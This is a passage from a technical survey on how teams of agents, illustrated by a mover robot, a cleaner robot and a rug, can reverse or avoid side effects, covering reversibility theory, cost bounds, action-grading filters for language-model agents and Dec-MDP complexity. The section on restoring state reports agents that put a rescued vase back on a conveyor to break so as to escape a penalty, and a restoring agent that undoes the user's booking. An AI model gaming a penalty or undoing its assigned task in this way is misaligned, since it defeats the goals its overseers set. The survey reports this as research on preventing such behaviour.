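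In each of these cases, the planner chooses actions only for the first agent. The next agent's policy is a fixed part of the problem description, like the walls and the fridge. If the cleaner's policy is to recharge in the corner, the planner calculates the loss from a rug that stays dirty and may send the mover the long way round. It can't find the better solution, in which the mover crosses the rug and the cleaner vacuums it, because it can't choose the cleaner's actions.

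## Formal results: when one agent can undo another's action

Before a planner sends the mover across the rug and the cleaner after it, it must establish that the cleaner can restore the rug. Planning researchers have studied a single-agent version of this problem, which is whether some sequence of other actions can undo a given action. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, call such a sequence a reverse plan. In their standard case, an agent notices partway through a plan that it has reached a state it did not intend, and backs up to an earlier one. Unlike the goal in ordinary planning, the state to return to is in general unknown. For example, a cleaner that finds a dirty rug cannot see whether the rug was clean before.

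Eiter and colleagues found the problem intractable in general. They suggest computing reverse plans in advance and storing them in a library, because looking up a stored plan is fast, in some cases taking time linear in the size of the problem.

### Reversible actions

Much of this research uses STRIPS, a simple language for the symbolic planning described earlier, in which a state is a set of true facts. An action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, adds the facts in $\mathrm{add}(a)$ and deletes those in $\mathrm{del}(a)$. An agent can take the action in state $s$ only if $s$ contains all the preconditions. The new state is then

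$$a[s] = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

and every fact on neither list stays as it was. The action is reversible in $s$ if some sequence of actions $\pi$ leads back, so that $\pi[a[s]] = s$.

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, generalised this to sets of states. An action is reversible on a set $S$ if a reverse plan exists for every state in $S$ where the agent can take the action. It is uniformly reversible if the same plan works for all of those states, and universally reversible if it is reversible on the set of all states. Loading a package onto a truck is both uniformly and universally reversible, because unloading the same package always undoes it.

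Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, describe a truck that drives from A to B on a one-way road. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the detour through C is a reverse plan that always works. If no road leads back, the drive is irreversible. If the truck can enter a place only when it is free, the detour works when C is free and fails when another truck is there, so the drive is uniformly reversible on some states but not all.

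### Adding the cleaner's actions

These definitions use one set of available actions without dividing it among agents. Extending them to a team requires only adding the teammate's actions to that set, though this extension is an illustration and not a published result. A mover's action is then irreversible for the mover but reversible for the team if no plan using only the mover's actions can reverse it, and a plan that also uses the cleaner's actions can.

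The table describes a small room in these terms. The mover always stands beside its box, and the rug lies between the west and east sides.

| Agent | Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mover | Push east | box west | box east, rug dirty | box west, rug clean |
| Mover | Push west | box east | box west, rug dirty | box east, rug clean |
| Cleaner | Go to rug | cleaner docked | cleaner at rug | cleaner docked |
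| Cleaner | Vacuum | cleaner at rug, rug dirty, battery full | rug clean, battery low | rug dirty, battery full |
| Cleaner | Return to dock | cleaner at rug | cleaner docked | cleaner at rug |
| Cleaner | Recharge | cleaner docked, battery low | battery full | battery low |

At the start, the box is west, the rug is clean, the cleaner is docked and its battery is full. After the mover pushes east, the box is east and the rug is dirty. The mover can push the box back, but neither of its actions adds the fact "rug clean", so on its own it can never restore the first state. With the cleaner's actions, this plan does:

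1. The mover pushes the box west.
2. The cleaner goes to the rug.
3. The cleaner vacuums.
4. The cleaner returns to its dock.
5. The cleaner recharges.

The plan is a correct reversal but a poor one to carry out, because its first step undoes the delivery. Steps 4 and 5 don't help clean the rug either. They are needed because vacuuming changed the cleaner's position and battery, which an exact reversal must also restore. If the battery lost a little capacity with each charge, no reverse plan would exist, even though the rug would be as clean as before.

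Krakovna and colleagues had the same problem with a single agent. In their box test, the sideways push counted as irreversible because the agent ended up on the other side of the box after pushing it back.

A team therefore has to judge reversal on chosen features. Let $F$ be the set of facts that somebody cares about. The reverse plan then only has to satisfy

$$\pi[a[s]] \cap F = s \cap F$$

If $F$ contains the two facts about the rug, the actions "go to rug" and "vacuum" are enough. The box stays where the mover delivered it, and the cleaner may finish anywhere and with any charge.

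### The teammate's own state

Chrpa, Faber and Morak also proved a theorem that limits what a team can guarantee to undo. In their formalism, a state assigns a value to each of several variables, such as whether the rug is clean or dirty. If every variable has at least two possible values, an action that changes only variables in its own precondition is universally and uniformly reversible exactly when it has a reverse plan that involves no variable outside that precondition. A plan that involves another variable, such as the cleaner's battery, either requires that variable to have a particular value or sets it to one. The agent could have acted when the battery had a different value, and from there the plan would either fail partway or end with the battery at the wrong value.

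The mover's push has a precondition about the box but none about the cleaner, so no fixed plan that uses the cleaner can exactly reverse the push in every state where the mover can make it. Requiring only that the rug be restored is a weaker condition, but the same plan still fails if the cleaner is already at the rug or its battery is low. A planner therefore has to record the conditions under which pushing over the rug is reversible.

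Chrpa and colleagues give an algorithm, adapted from the 2020 work, that finds these conditions along with the reverse plan. It keeps two lists, one of what must have been true before the action and one of what is true now. Each time it adds an action to the reverse plan, it adds any precondition not yet settled to the first list and updates the second. It stops when everything on the first list is true again. For example, when the action is a push over a clean rug, the first list begins with "box west, rug clean". Going to the rug adds "cleaner docked", and vacuuming adds "battery full". Recharging makes the last item on the list true again, and the algorithm returns the five-step plan with the conditions under which it works.

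If the rug was dirty before the push, the mover can restore the earlier state alone by pushing the box back. Vacuuming would then leave the room cleaner than it was, which is welcome but isn't a reversal under the strict definition. The push leaves the box east and the rug dirty whether the rug was clean or dirty before, so a cleaner that sees only the current state can't tell which earlier state it is meant to restore.

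### Uncertain outcomes

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the definitions to actions with several possible outcomes, such as actions that can fail. A reverse policy replaces a fixed plan. An action is weakly reversible if, after each of its outcomes, the policy has some chance of returning to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if the policy is certain to return there eventually. This assumes fairness, meaning that every possible outcome of an action occurs sooner or later if the agent repeats the action forever.

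In their example, somebody airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the door sometimes fails, but one can try again. Closing the window sometimes breaks it, and nothing repairs a broken window, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. It becomes strongly reversible if there is also a way to close the window that can't break it but requires the door to be shut first, because closing the door and then the window this way always works.

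If the vacuum sometimes leaves dirt behind, the cleaner can vacuum again, so crossing the rug is strongly reversible on the rug's features. If the vacuum sometimes tears the rug, crossing is only weakly reversible, and a mover that relies on the cleaner risks leaving the owner with a torn rug instead of a dirty one.

The 2024 paper also uses a coin toss to show why a policy may need to depend on the past. Tossing a coin is strongly reversible because the agent can keep tossing until the original face comes up again. But the agent has to know which face that was, since a single policy for both cases would toss again on heads and on tails and never stop.

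Med and colleagues ran their tests on 20 standard benchmark domains. Averaged over the domains, 34.8% of actions were weakly reversible by one policy from every state, 33.5% were irreversible in every state, and the tests were inconclusive for the remaining 31.7%. Nearly all the weakly reversible actions were also strongly reversible (32.4% of all actions). This is encouraging, but the figures reflect how designers wrote those benchmarks, and nobody has made such a count for household robots.

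### How hard it is to check

In the worst case, deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning. The table gives the results for several versions of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem description, and the best known methods for them can take exponential time. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time. NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are even larger classes.

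| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Certain outcomes, a separate reverse plan allowed for each state | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, weak reversal | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, strong reversal | EXPTIME-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, strong reversal by one policy for all states | EXPTIME-hard and in NEXPTIME |
| General action templates, fixed set of objects | EXPSPACE-complete |
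| General action templates, any objects, any condition on the state | Undecidable |
| General action templates, one plan that works in every state | PSPACE-complete |

Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) present the results for uncertain outcomes in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*. They could not close the gap for a single strong policy, and they trace the difficulty to shared states. If the ways back to two starting states pass through the same state, the policy cannot know there which starting state to return to, which is the same problem as with the coin.

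The last three rows come from *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026), which studies templates such as "load package $p$ onto truck $t$" that stand for many concrete actions. The template version of the problem is undecidable only because the condition on the state can be any sentence of first-order logic. If one reverse plan has to work in every state, testing a single concrete instance decides the question for the whole template. For example, if "spill on floor tile $x$" were such a reverse plan for "scrub floor tile $x$", one test would cover every tile in the building.

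A planner with a full view of the room and control of both robots can apply these results unchanged, because it can treat the cleaner as a few more variables and actions. These can still multiply the number of states to search. Despite the worst-case complexity, Med and colleagues measured average solving times below 0.2 seconds for each kind of benchmark test, partly because their method uses only the variables in the action's precondition.

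Discarding every reverse action that involves another variable is a poor fit for teams, because all of the cleaner's actions involve its position or its battery. For the mover's push, the test would discard vacuuming before the search began. It would leave the push unsettled even though the cleaner is next to the rug.

### Reversal within a cost bound

A reverse plan can exist and still take many steps. The count of goal side effects described earlier ignored this, so a crossing had no side effect even if the cleaner needed 300 steps to vacuum. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give each action a positive cost and call an action $k$-bounded reversible if its outcomes can be undone at a cost of at most $k$. For weak reversal, the cost is the lowest cost of a successful way back from the worst outcome. For strong reversal,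 it is the highest possible cost of the way back.

They illustrate this with a shopping agent. Every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart either works or fails because the item has sold out. The agent can undo the first outcome by removing the item and the second by searching again, so the strong bound is 1. After placing an order, the agent can cancel, search and add the item to the cart again for a cost of 3 if the shop hasn't shipped it. If the shop has shipped it, the agent must return it first, so the weak bound is $10+1+1=12$.

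The strong bound for placing the order is infinite because reversing it requires adding the item to the cart, which can fail and force the agent to search and try again. Under the fairness assumption the agent eventually succeeds, but the number of attempts has no upper limit. The order is therefore strongly reversible under the older theory, even though no finite budget is guaranteed to cover the reversal. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo suggest that an agent should act freely when the strong bound is small and ask a person when there is no acceptable bound.

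Canonaco and colleagues applied their method to 1,871 actions from the same benchmarks. It certified 900 as weakly reversible, found 158 irreversible and left 813 unclassified. Of the 900, 383 had a finite strong bound, and undoing one of these never took more than two actions when every action cost 1. Another 506 had a strong reverse policy with no limit on its cost, though 504 of those came from a single travel domain. The method uses the same shortcut as the 2024 tests, so its bounds are upper limits, and a plan that went through other variables might have a lower cost.

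Under a bound of 5 steps, the mover could cross the rug if the cleaner needs 3 steps, but not if the cleaner needs 300. The bound ignores what the mover gains by crossing. It also ignores probabilities, so an outcome that takes many steps to undo counts in full however rarely it happens. If the vacuum jams once in a thousand runs and the repair takes 50 steps, the push has a bound of at least 50.

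### Four grades of action

Designers of software agents often want something simpler than a computed bound. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort the actions of language-model agents into four grades by what it takes to undo them. They adapted the scheme from database research, where long transactions need a way to be undone partway through. The last column below applies the grades to the mover and cleaner.

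| Grade | Meaning | Software example | Mover and cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing in the world | Reading a file | Photographing the rug |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it | Leaving dirt that the vacuum lifts |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a remedy leaves an acceptable state | Sending an email, then a correction | Leaving grease, then buying a new rug |
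| Irreversible | No remedy, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting unique data without a backup | Ruining an heirloom |

The name of the first grade, "idempotent", is a little misleading. An operation is normally called idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as with deleting a file. Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an action that doesn't change the outside world and so needs no undoing.

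Their main claim is that the losses from actions in the last two grades don't depend on how capable the agent is. Suppose a user changes their mind halfway through a task, after the agent has taken an action that conflicts with the new request. If the action is compensable, the remedy takes someone's time or money. If it is irreversible, such as sending an email, the agent can't fully meet the new request. This follows directly from the definitions. They advise changing the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function to a booking service, or postponing irreversible steps. A complementary teammate also changes the grades, so a table of grades drawn up for one agent can be wrong for a team that includes it.

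Zhai, Li and Wang also define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that fall into the first two grades. From this ratio they derive a minimum number of costly actions to expect in a run. The derivation requires the agent to use its tools about equally often, but an agent with four tools, one of which sends email, might never use the email tool or might use only that one.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns grading into a filter that checks a language-model agent's actions before they happen. A person writes a table that puts each tool into one of five tiers: it has an exact inverse, it has an inverse while some condition holds, it has a remedy that loses something, it permanently uses something up, or it has effects outside the system. Each undoing step gets a score from 0 to 1, the whole reverse plan gets the score of its weakest step, and the filter blocks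 any action that scores below 0.80. If the table sets the loss from a cancellation fee at 0.3, cancelling scores at most 0.7, so the filter blocks the booking. Ten such fees score the same as one, whereas a bound on total cost would add them up.

The filter helped weaker models on airline bookings but often hindered performance elsewhere. Across six models and three kinds of task, it raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations. On retail tasks, it cut the strongest model's score from 0.38 to 0.17. Kang and colleagues stress that their recoverability score doesn't establish that an action is safe or that the user permitted it. For example, an agent may be able to restore a file that it should not have deleted.

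### What should be restored

The five-step plan for the rug began by taking the box back. Researchers who study single agents call this problem the offsetting incentive. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward for taking the vase off. Its penalty uses the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 20 steps remain. The agent loses 20 points if it leaves the vase in safety, but only a few if it puts the vase back on the belt to break, and it has already collected its reward. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with this baseline put the vase back whenever there was any penalty for having taken it off.

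A team that shares such a penalty has the same incentive, and any member can act on it. For example, one robot could rescue the vase and another could return it to the belt. The problem can also arise without penalties. Suppose a software agent books the flight its user asked for but cancels a hotel room by mistake. A second agent, told to restore the account to its state that morning, rebooks the hotel but also cancels the flight. A second agent that can undo more actions will also undo more of the task. The cleaner in the example is harmless only because it can't push boxes.

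Krakovna and colleagues remedy this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which penalises each change only once. Putting the vase back then avoids no later penalties, so the agent has no incentive to do it. In a team, however, this also removes the incentive to clean up. The mover has already been penalised for the dirt when the cleaner arrives, and vacuuming doesn't reduce that penalty. Under relative reachability, vacuuming adds no new penalty. Under attainable utility it does, because that measure also penalises gains. In the earlier example with two auxiliary functions, dirtying the rug lowered the attainable points from 20 to 12, a penalty of 8/20 = 0.4. Vacuuming restores the 8 points but adds a penalty of 8/12 = 0.67, because the change is measured against the 12 points attainable while the rug is dirty. Both figures are before multiplying by the weight of the penalty.

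The other remedy is to say what counts. Let $G$ be the facts that make up the finished task and $F$ the features to protect. The team then looks for a reverse plan with

$$G \subseteq \pi[a[s]] \quad\text{and}\quad \pi[a[s]] \cap F = s \cap F$$

With "box east" in $G$ and the rug in $F$, the cleaner vacuums and nobody touches the box. $G$ has to contain the lasting result, not just the event that earned the reward. "Somebody took the vase off the belt" remains true even after the vase has gone back and broken, so $G$ also needs "the vase is off the belt", which stops being true when the vase goes back.

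A person has to write both lists, which takes a lot of effort, and Krakovna and colleagues doubt that such lists can keep up with complicated environments. The state $s$ can also go out of date. If the owner spreads a dust sheet over the rug after the mover has passed, a teammate that compares the room with an old record will take the sheet away, unless it can tell the owner's changes from the mover's. A reverse plan does not fix anything that nobody listed. If the mover also shifted a plant out of the light, the cleaner will vacuum the rug but leave the plant where it is.

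## Formal models: planning for task reward and side effects as a team

A reverse plan shows that the cleaner can restore the rug, but the team still has to decide whether to spend the cleaner's time on that or send the mover the long way round. To decide, the team needs one plan for both robots and a rule for weighing extra work against damage. It also needs a model of what each robot knows while it works, because the cleaner may be in another room when the mover crosses the rug.

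### Three plans for two robots

Suppose the mover's short route takes 4 steps and dirties the rug, while its long route takes 9 steps and leaves the rug clean. The cleaner's own job, such as sweeping the kitchen, takes 6 steps, or 8 if the cleaner also vacuums the rug afterwards. The penalty is 10 if the dirt stays. If the cleaner removes it, the penalty is 3, because people see a dirty rug for a while and vacuuming wears the rug slightly. Task performance is measured by the total number of steps the two robots take, where fewer is better.

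| Plan | Mover's steps | Cleaner's steps | Total steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross and leave the dirt | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Go round | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Cross, then clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 3 |

Lexicographic planning extends to the team directly. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total steps under joint policy $\pi$, $C^*$ the lowest possible total and $N(\pi)$ the expected penalty. With a team slack of $\delta$ steps, the planner solves

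$$\min_{\pi} N(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) \le C^* + \delta$$

Here $C^*$ is 10. A slack of 1 allows 11 steps, so the mover crosses and the dirt stays. A slack of 3 allows 13 steps, and the best plan is to cross and clean. This is the best plan for any slack from 2 up to just under 5. A slack of 5 allows 15 steps, and the mover goes round.

The single-agent algorithm that computes the smallest slack for avoiding all side effects would return 5 here, because it rules out crossing the rug and therefore excludes plans that involve cleaning. Cleaning removes 7 points of penalty for 2 extra steps, whereas going round removes 10 points for 5 extra steps.

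Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, give each agent a slack of its own instead. The condition on the total then becomes one condition per agent:

$$C_i(\pi_i) \le C_i^* + \delta_i \quad\text{for every agent } i$$

Each robot can check this condition without knowing the others' tasks, and no robot has to do all the extra work. However, one robot cannot use slack that another leaves unused. If the team splits a slack of 3 equally, each robot may take 1.5 extra steps. The cleaner needs 2 to vacuum and the mover needs 5 to go round, so neither is possible and the dirt stays. Giving the cleaner 2 steps and the mover 1 would have allowed the cleaning. An equal split of 5 steps allows cleaning but not the long route, which needs a total of 10. Any joint policy that meets the individual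 limits also meets a team limit equal to their sum, but the reverse does not hold, so individual slacks can never achieve a lower penalty than a shared slack of the same total size.

A planner can also minimize the sum of the two objectives, with a weight $w$ on the penalty. The total is then $10+10w$ for leaving the dirt, $15$ for going round and $12+3w$ for cleaning. Cleaning has the lowest total when $w$ is between 2/7 and 1. Leaving the dirt is best below that range, and going round is best above it.

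For weights between 1/2 and 1, the robots will miss the best plan if they improve their policies one at a time. With $w = 0.6$, an initial plan in which the mover goes round costs 15. If only the mover changes its policy, it crosses a rug that nobody will clean, and the cost rises to 16. If only the cleaner changes, it vacuums a clean rug, and the cost rises to 17. Both have to change together to reach the cleaning plan, which costs 13.8.

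The cleaner may also fail. If vacuuming works with probability $p$ and a failure leaves the full penalty of 10, the expected penalty of the cleaning plan is $3p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 7p$. The plan is then best when

$$\frac{2}{7p} < w < \frac{3}{10-7p}$$

Some weight satisfies both conditions only if $p$ is greater than 4/7 (about 57%). Below that threshold, the team does better by mixing the other two plans. If the mover goes round on 40% of deliveries and the cleaner never vacuums, the team averages 12 steps and a penalty of 6. Cleaning also takes 12 steps, but its expected penalty is 6.5 when $p = 0.5$. A slack-based planner that considers only the three fixed plans would still choose cleaning at a slack of 3, because 6.5 is less than 10.

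The result also depends on how the team counts time. If the owner cares only about when both robots have finished, the three plans take 6, 9 and 8 steps, because the robots work in parallel. The long route then adds only 3 steps, and cleaning is best only for weights between 2/7 and 1/3.

### What each robot knows

So far, the robots have known everything they needed. If the mover always crosses, the cleaner can vacuum at a time they agreed on in advance, without hearing from the mover. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, assume that cooperating agents can share information fully while they plan, and that limits on sharing apply only once they start work. Those limits begin to matter when the mover's behaviour depends on something only the mover can see.

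Suppose the door to the short route is locked on half of all days, and the mover finds out whether it is locked at no extra cost. The weight is still 0.6. If the mover crosses whenever it can and the cleaner always vacuums, the cost is 13.8 on open days and 17 on locked days, or 15.4 on average. If the cleaner never vacuums, the average is 15.5. Without sharing information, the team does best by sending the mover the long way round every day, at a cost of 15. If the cleaner knew whether the door was locked, the average would be 14.4.

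A Dec-MDP represents this kind of ignorance. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the model for two agents, and it extends to any number. Besides the joint states, joint actions, transition function and shared reward described earlier, it has:

- a set of possible observations for each agent, $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$, and a function $O$ that gives the probability of each pair of observations;
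- a horizon $H$, the number of steps for which the team acts.

For the model to be a Dec-MDP, the agents' combined observations must also determine the state. In the example, the mover knows whether it crossed and the cleaner knows whether it vacuumed. Together, these facts determine whether the rug is dirty, but neither robot knows both. Without this condition, the model is a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), in which even the combined observations may not reveal the full state.

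Each agent's policy maps the whole sequence of its observations so far to an action, because old observations may carry clues about what the teammate has done. This makes the number of possible policies enormous. With two possible observations and a horizon of 10, there are 1,023 different sequences an agent might have to act on. If it has two actions, it has $2^{1023}$ possible policies, a number with 308 digits.

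Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method avoids this difficulty in general. They compared how hard it is, in single-agent and multi-agent problems, to decide whether some policy reaches a given value. For an MDP, in which the agent sees the full state, the question is P-complete, so a computer can answer it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For a partially observable MDP, it is PSPACE-complete. For a Dec-MDP with two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems that an idealised machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the Dec-MDP question. If the horizon is infinite, the problem is undecidable. Approximation does not help in the worst case, because finding a near-optimal joint policy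 is still in the NEXP range, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein report.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiles. The puzzle gives the width of a square board, some types of tile and rules about which types may lie side by side, and asks whether somebody can cover the board without breaking the rules. Because the width is written in binary, 30 digits are enough to describe a board a billion squares wide. Bernstein and colleagues convert any such puzzle into a Dec-MDP in four phases:

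1. The process picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit.
2. Each agent names a tile for its own square.
3. Each agent repeats the position of its square, bit by bit, and the process checks one bit that the agent cannot identify in advance.
4. If the two squares are the same or adjacent and the tiles break a rule, the team receives a penalty.

Neither agent knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of avoiding every penalty only by agreeing beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire board. Finding the best joint policy is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. A team of robots faces a milder version of this problem, because the cleaner's policy has to suit everything the mover might have done where the cleaner could not see.

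### When each robot can plan alone

Many teams have more structure than the tile puzzle. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, divide the state into a part for each agent and a part for outside conditions, such as the weather, that no agent affects. They then state four conditions:

- Transition independence: as before, each agent's actions change only its own part of the state, though outside conditions may affect that part too.
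- Observation independence: what an agent observes depends only on its own local state and action.
- Local full observability: each agent always knows its own local state.
- Reward independence: maximising each agent's own reward also maximises the team's, as when the team's reward is a sum.

Leaving out the outside conditions, transition independence means that the joint transition function is a product:

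$$T(s,a,s') = \prod_i T_i(s_i,a_i,s'_i)$$

The problem splits into one ordinary MDP per agent only if all four conditions hold. For example, a mover and a cleaner that work in separate buildings can each compute a best policy alone, and together these policies form the best joint policy.

Becker and colleagues studied teams that meet the first three conditions but not the last. In their example, rovers explore neighbouring areas of Mars without communicating, and some sites lie on the boundary between two areas. Two photographs of one site may be worth more than twice as much as one because they allow a 3D model, while repeating an experiment adds little. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that an agent in such a team can ignore its past observations and act on its current local state and the time. With two local states and 10 time steps, this leaves about a million policies instead of $2^{1023}$.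 The planning problem becomes NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but the best known methods for finding one take exponential time in the worst case.

A penalty for joint side effects fits this class when the agents affect each other only through the penalty. For example, when warehouse robots together block a corridor, each robot still moves as it would alone, and only the penalty depends on how many of them are in the corridor.

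Even the rug fits, if the cleaner works blind. Suppose the cleaner never sees the dirt, and vacuuming always takes 2 steps whether the rug is dirty or clean. The planner charges the mover 10 for crossing and adds a credit of 7 if the mover crosses and the cleaner vacuums afterwards, which leaves the penalty of 3. Becker and colleagues' coverage set algorithm can then find the best joint policy. It relies on the fact that the mover's policy matters to the cleaner only through the probability $x$ that the mover crosses. With a weight of 0.6, the credit is worth 4.2 steps, so the cleaner's cost is 6 if it skips the rug and $8 - 4.2x$ if it vacuums. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

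1. It solves the cleaner's problem at the two extremes. At $x=0$ the best policy is to skip the rug, and at $x=1$ it is to vacuum.
2. It finds the point where the two costs are equal, which is $x = 0.48$, and solves the cleaner's problem there. No new policy does better, so these two cover every case.
3. It computes the mover's best reply to each. If the cleaner skips the rug, the mover goes round and the team's cost is 15. If the cleaner vacuums, the mover crosses and the cost is 13.8.
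4. It returns the cheaper pair.

The algorithm finds the cleaning plan that the robots missed when they changed their policies one at a time, because it considers every cleaner policy that could be best against some mover policy, including those that are bad against the mover's present policy. By contrast, Goldman and Zilberstein mention a 2003 search method by Nair and colleagues that finds only a locally optimal joint policy.

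### Why cleaning breaks the independence

A cleaner that acts without checking the rug wastes 2 steps on every day when the door is locked. A sensible cleaner would look at the rug first, but that violates the model's assumption of observation independence. Becker and colleagues illustrate this assumption with the example that if one rover leaves a marker on a rock, the other must not be able to detect it. Dirt on the rug is such a marker, and the cleaner is on the team because it can detect and remove the dirt.

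Transition independence fails as well, because both robots change the rug. If vacuuming dirt takes longer than vacuuming a clean rug, or the cleaner can vacuum only when there is dirt, the cleaner's own next state also depends on the mover. Becker and colleagues can represent some effects of timing, such as an extra reward if one agent finishes a job before another agent starts the next, by listing a separate pair of events for each possible time. But the first job can change only the reward for the second, not how long it takes or anything else about it that the second agent can observe.

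*Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) showed that even such a small exception can restore the problem's full difficulty. The problem is NEXP-complete again if the rewards are independent but the transitions and observations are not. A model in which agents interact only by changing which actions are available to one another is also NEXP-complete, though researchers had previously thought it easier. That model resembles the rug example, since the mover's crossing gives the cleaner something to vacuum.

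Preventing side effects and cleaning them up therefore differ in worst-case difficulty. When a team prevents joint damage, the agents' transitions can often stay independent, with only a shared penalty linking them. If one agent repairs what another has done, they also share part of the state. This difference matters for teams with many robots and many things to repair, but a problem with one mover, one cleaner and one rug is small enough to solve by brute force.

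### Event-driven interactions

Becker, Zilberstein and Lesser proposed a model in 2004 for agents that are independent except at a few specific points. Allen and Zilberstein restate it for two agents. A primitive event is one transition by one agent: a local state, an action and the next local state. An event is a set of these, and it has occurred if any one of them is in the agent's history. A dependency links an event of one agent to certain state-action pairs of the other:

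$$d^k_{ij} = \langle E^k_i,\, D^k_j \rangle$$

When agent $j$ takes an action listed in $D^k_j$, its transition probabilities depend on an indicator $b$, which is 1 if event $E^k_i$ has occurred and 0 otherwise:

$$T_j(s_j, a_j, b, s'_j)$$

After taking the action, the agent observes the value of $b$. The two agents are otherwise independent, and the team's reward is the sum of their individual rewards.

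The rug needs one dependency. The event $E$ is "the mover pushes the box over the rug", at whatever time this happens, and $D$ contains the cleaner's vacuuming. Vacuuming leads to a local state that records "I have removed dirt" if $b$ is 1, and "the rug was clean" if $b$ is 0. The penalty depends on both agents, but the planner can split it by giving the mover a reward of −10 for crossing and the cleaner +7 for reaching the "I have removed dirt" state. The cleaner's reward doesn't encourage the team to create dirt, because the team maximises the sum of the rewards, and a dirty rug that the cleaner vacuums still gives 3 less than a rug that stayed clean.

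This makes the cleaner's visit informative. Suppose that looking at the rug takes 1 of the 2 cleaning steps, and that the cleaner can stop there if the rug is clean. The cost is still 13.8 on open days, and it falls from 17 to 16 on locked days. The average is 14.9, slightly lower than the cost of sending the mover round every day.

The model is limited for repair because the indicator records whether the event has ever occurred and does not return to 0 after the cleaning. If the mover crosses again, the planner needs a separate event for the second delivery. The number of dependencies therefore grows with both the length of the plan and the number of rugs. Allen and Zilberstein proved that event-driven problems are NEXP-complete when the number of dependencies grows in proportion to the number of states. When it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the worst-case complexity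 drops to NP. This approach therefore suits a cleaner that looks after one hallway much better than one that serves a whole building.

Two other models closely match the cleaning problem. *Offline Planning For Communication By Exploiting Structured Interactions In Decentralized MDPs* introduces "Event-Driven Interaction with Complex Rewards", which lets agents affect each other's transitions and rewards at specified points. With that model, the planner would not have to divide the rug's penalty by hand. In *A Polynomial Algorithm for Decentralized Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Constraints*, Beynier and Mouaddib model agents that complete a set of tasks under time limits and precedence constraints without communicating. "Vacuum only after the mover has crossed" is a precedence constraint.

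### Planning with communication

The mover could also tell the cleaner when it has crossed. Goldman and Zilberstein add communication to the model by giving the agents an alphabet of messages and a cost for sending each one, with no cost for silence. In the example with the locked door, if the mover sends a message only on the days when it crosses, the cleaner can infer from silence that the rug is clean and skip the trip. This reduces the average from 14.9 to 14.4 before the cost of the messages. The mover sends a message on half of all days, so messages are worth sending if each one costs less than 1 step.

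Goldman and Zilberstein also describe indirect communication, in which one agent's action changes what another observes. The cleaner learns about the dirt this way when passing the rug, although the mover did not intend the dirt as a signal.

If messages carry no penalty and together reveal the whole state, the agents should send them at every step. The team then acts as one agent that sees everything and controls every robot, and the problem is P-complete again. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, or shared estimate of the situation, among agents with separate observations. A channel that makes all observations public restores one. If messages carry a penalty, however, Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged for every class of problem they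 considered.

The table collects these results for problems with a finite horizon.

| Who knows what | Version with the rug | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One planner sees everything | A controller with a camera in every room directs both robots | P-complete |
| One planner sees only part | The controller has no camera on the rug | PSPACE-complete |
| Agents see different parts, no special structure | The cleaner has to guess what the mover did | NEXP-complete |
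| Agents are independent in every respect | The robots work in separate buildings | P-complete |
| Agents share only a reward | The cleaner vacuums on schedule and never sees dirt | NP-complete |
| Agents interact through events | The cleaner finds out at the rug whether the mover crossed | NEXP-complete, easier with few dependencies |
| Agents exchange all observations for free | The mover reports every step | P-complete |

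Central planning with full communication is the simplest way to include cleaning because it requires no independence assumptions. Planning time is polynomial in the number of joint states, but that number multiplies with every robot, as in the earlier example of ten robots on a floor of 100 squares.

### Planners for joint side effects

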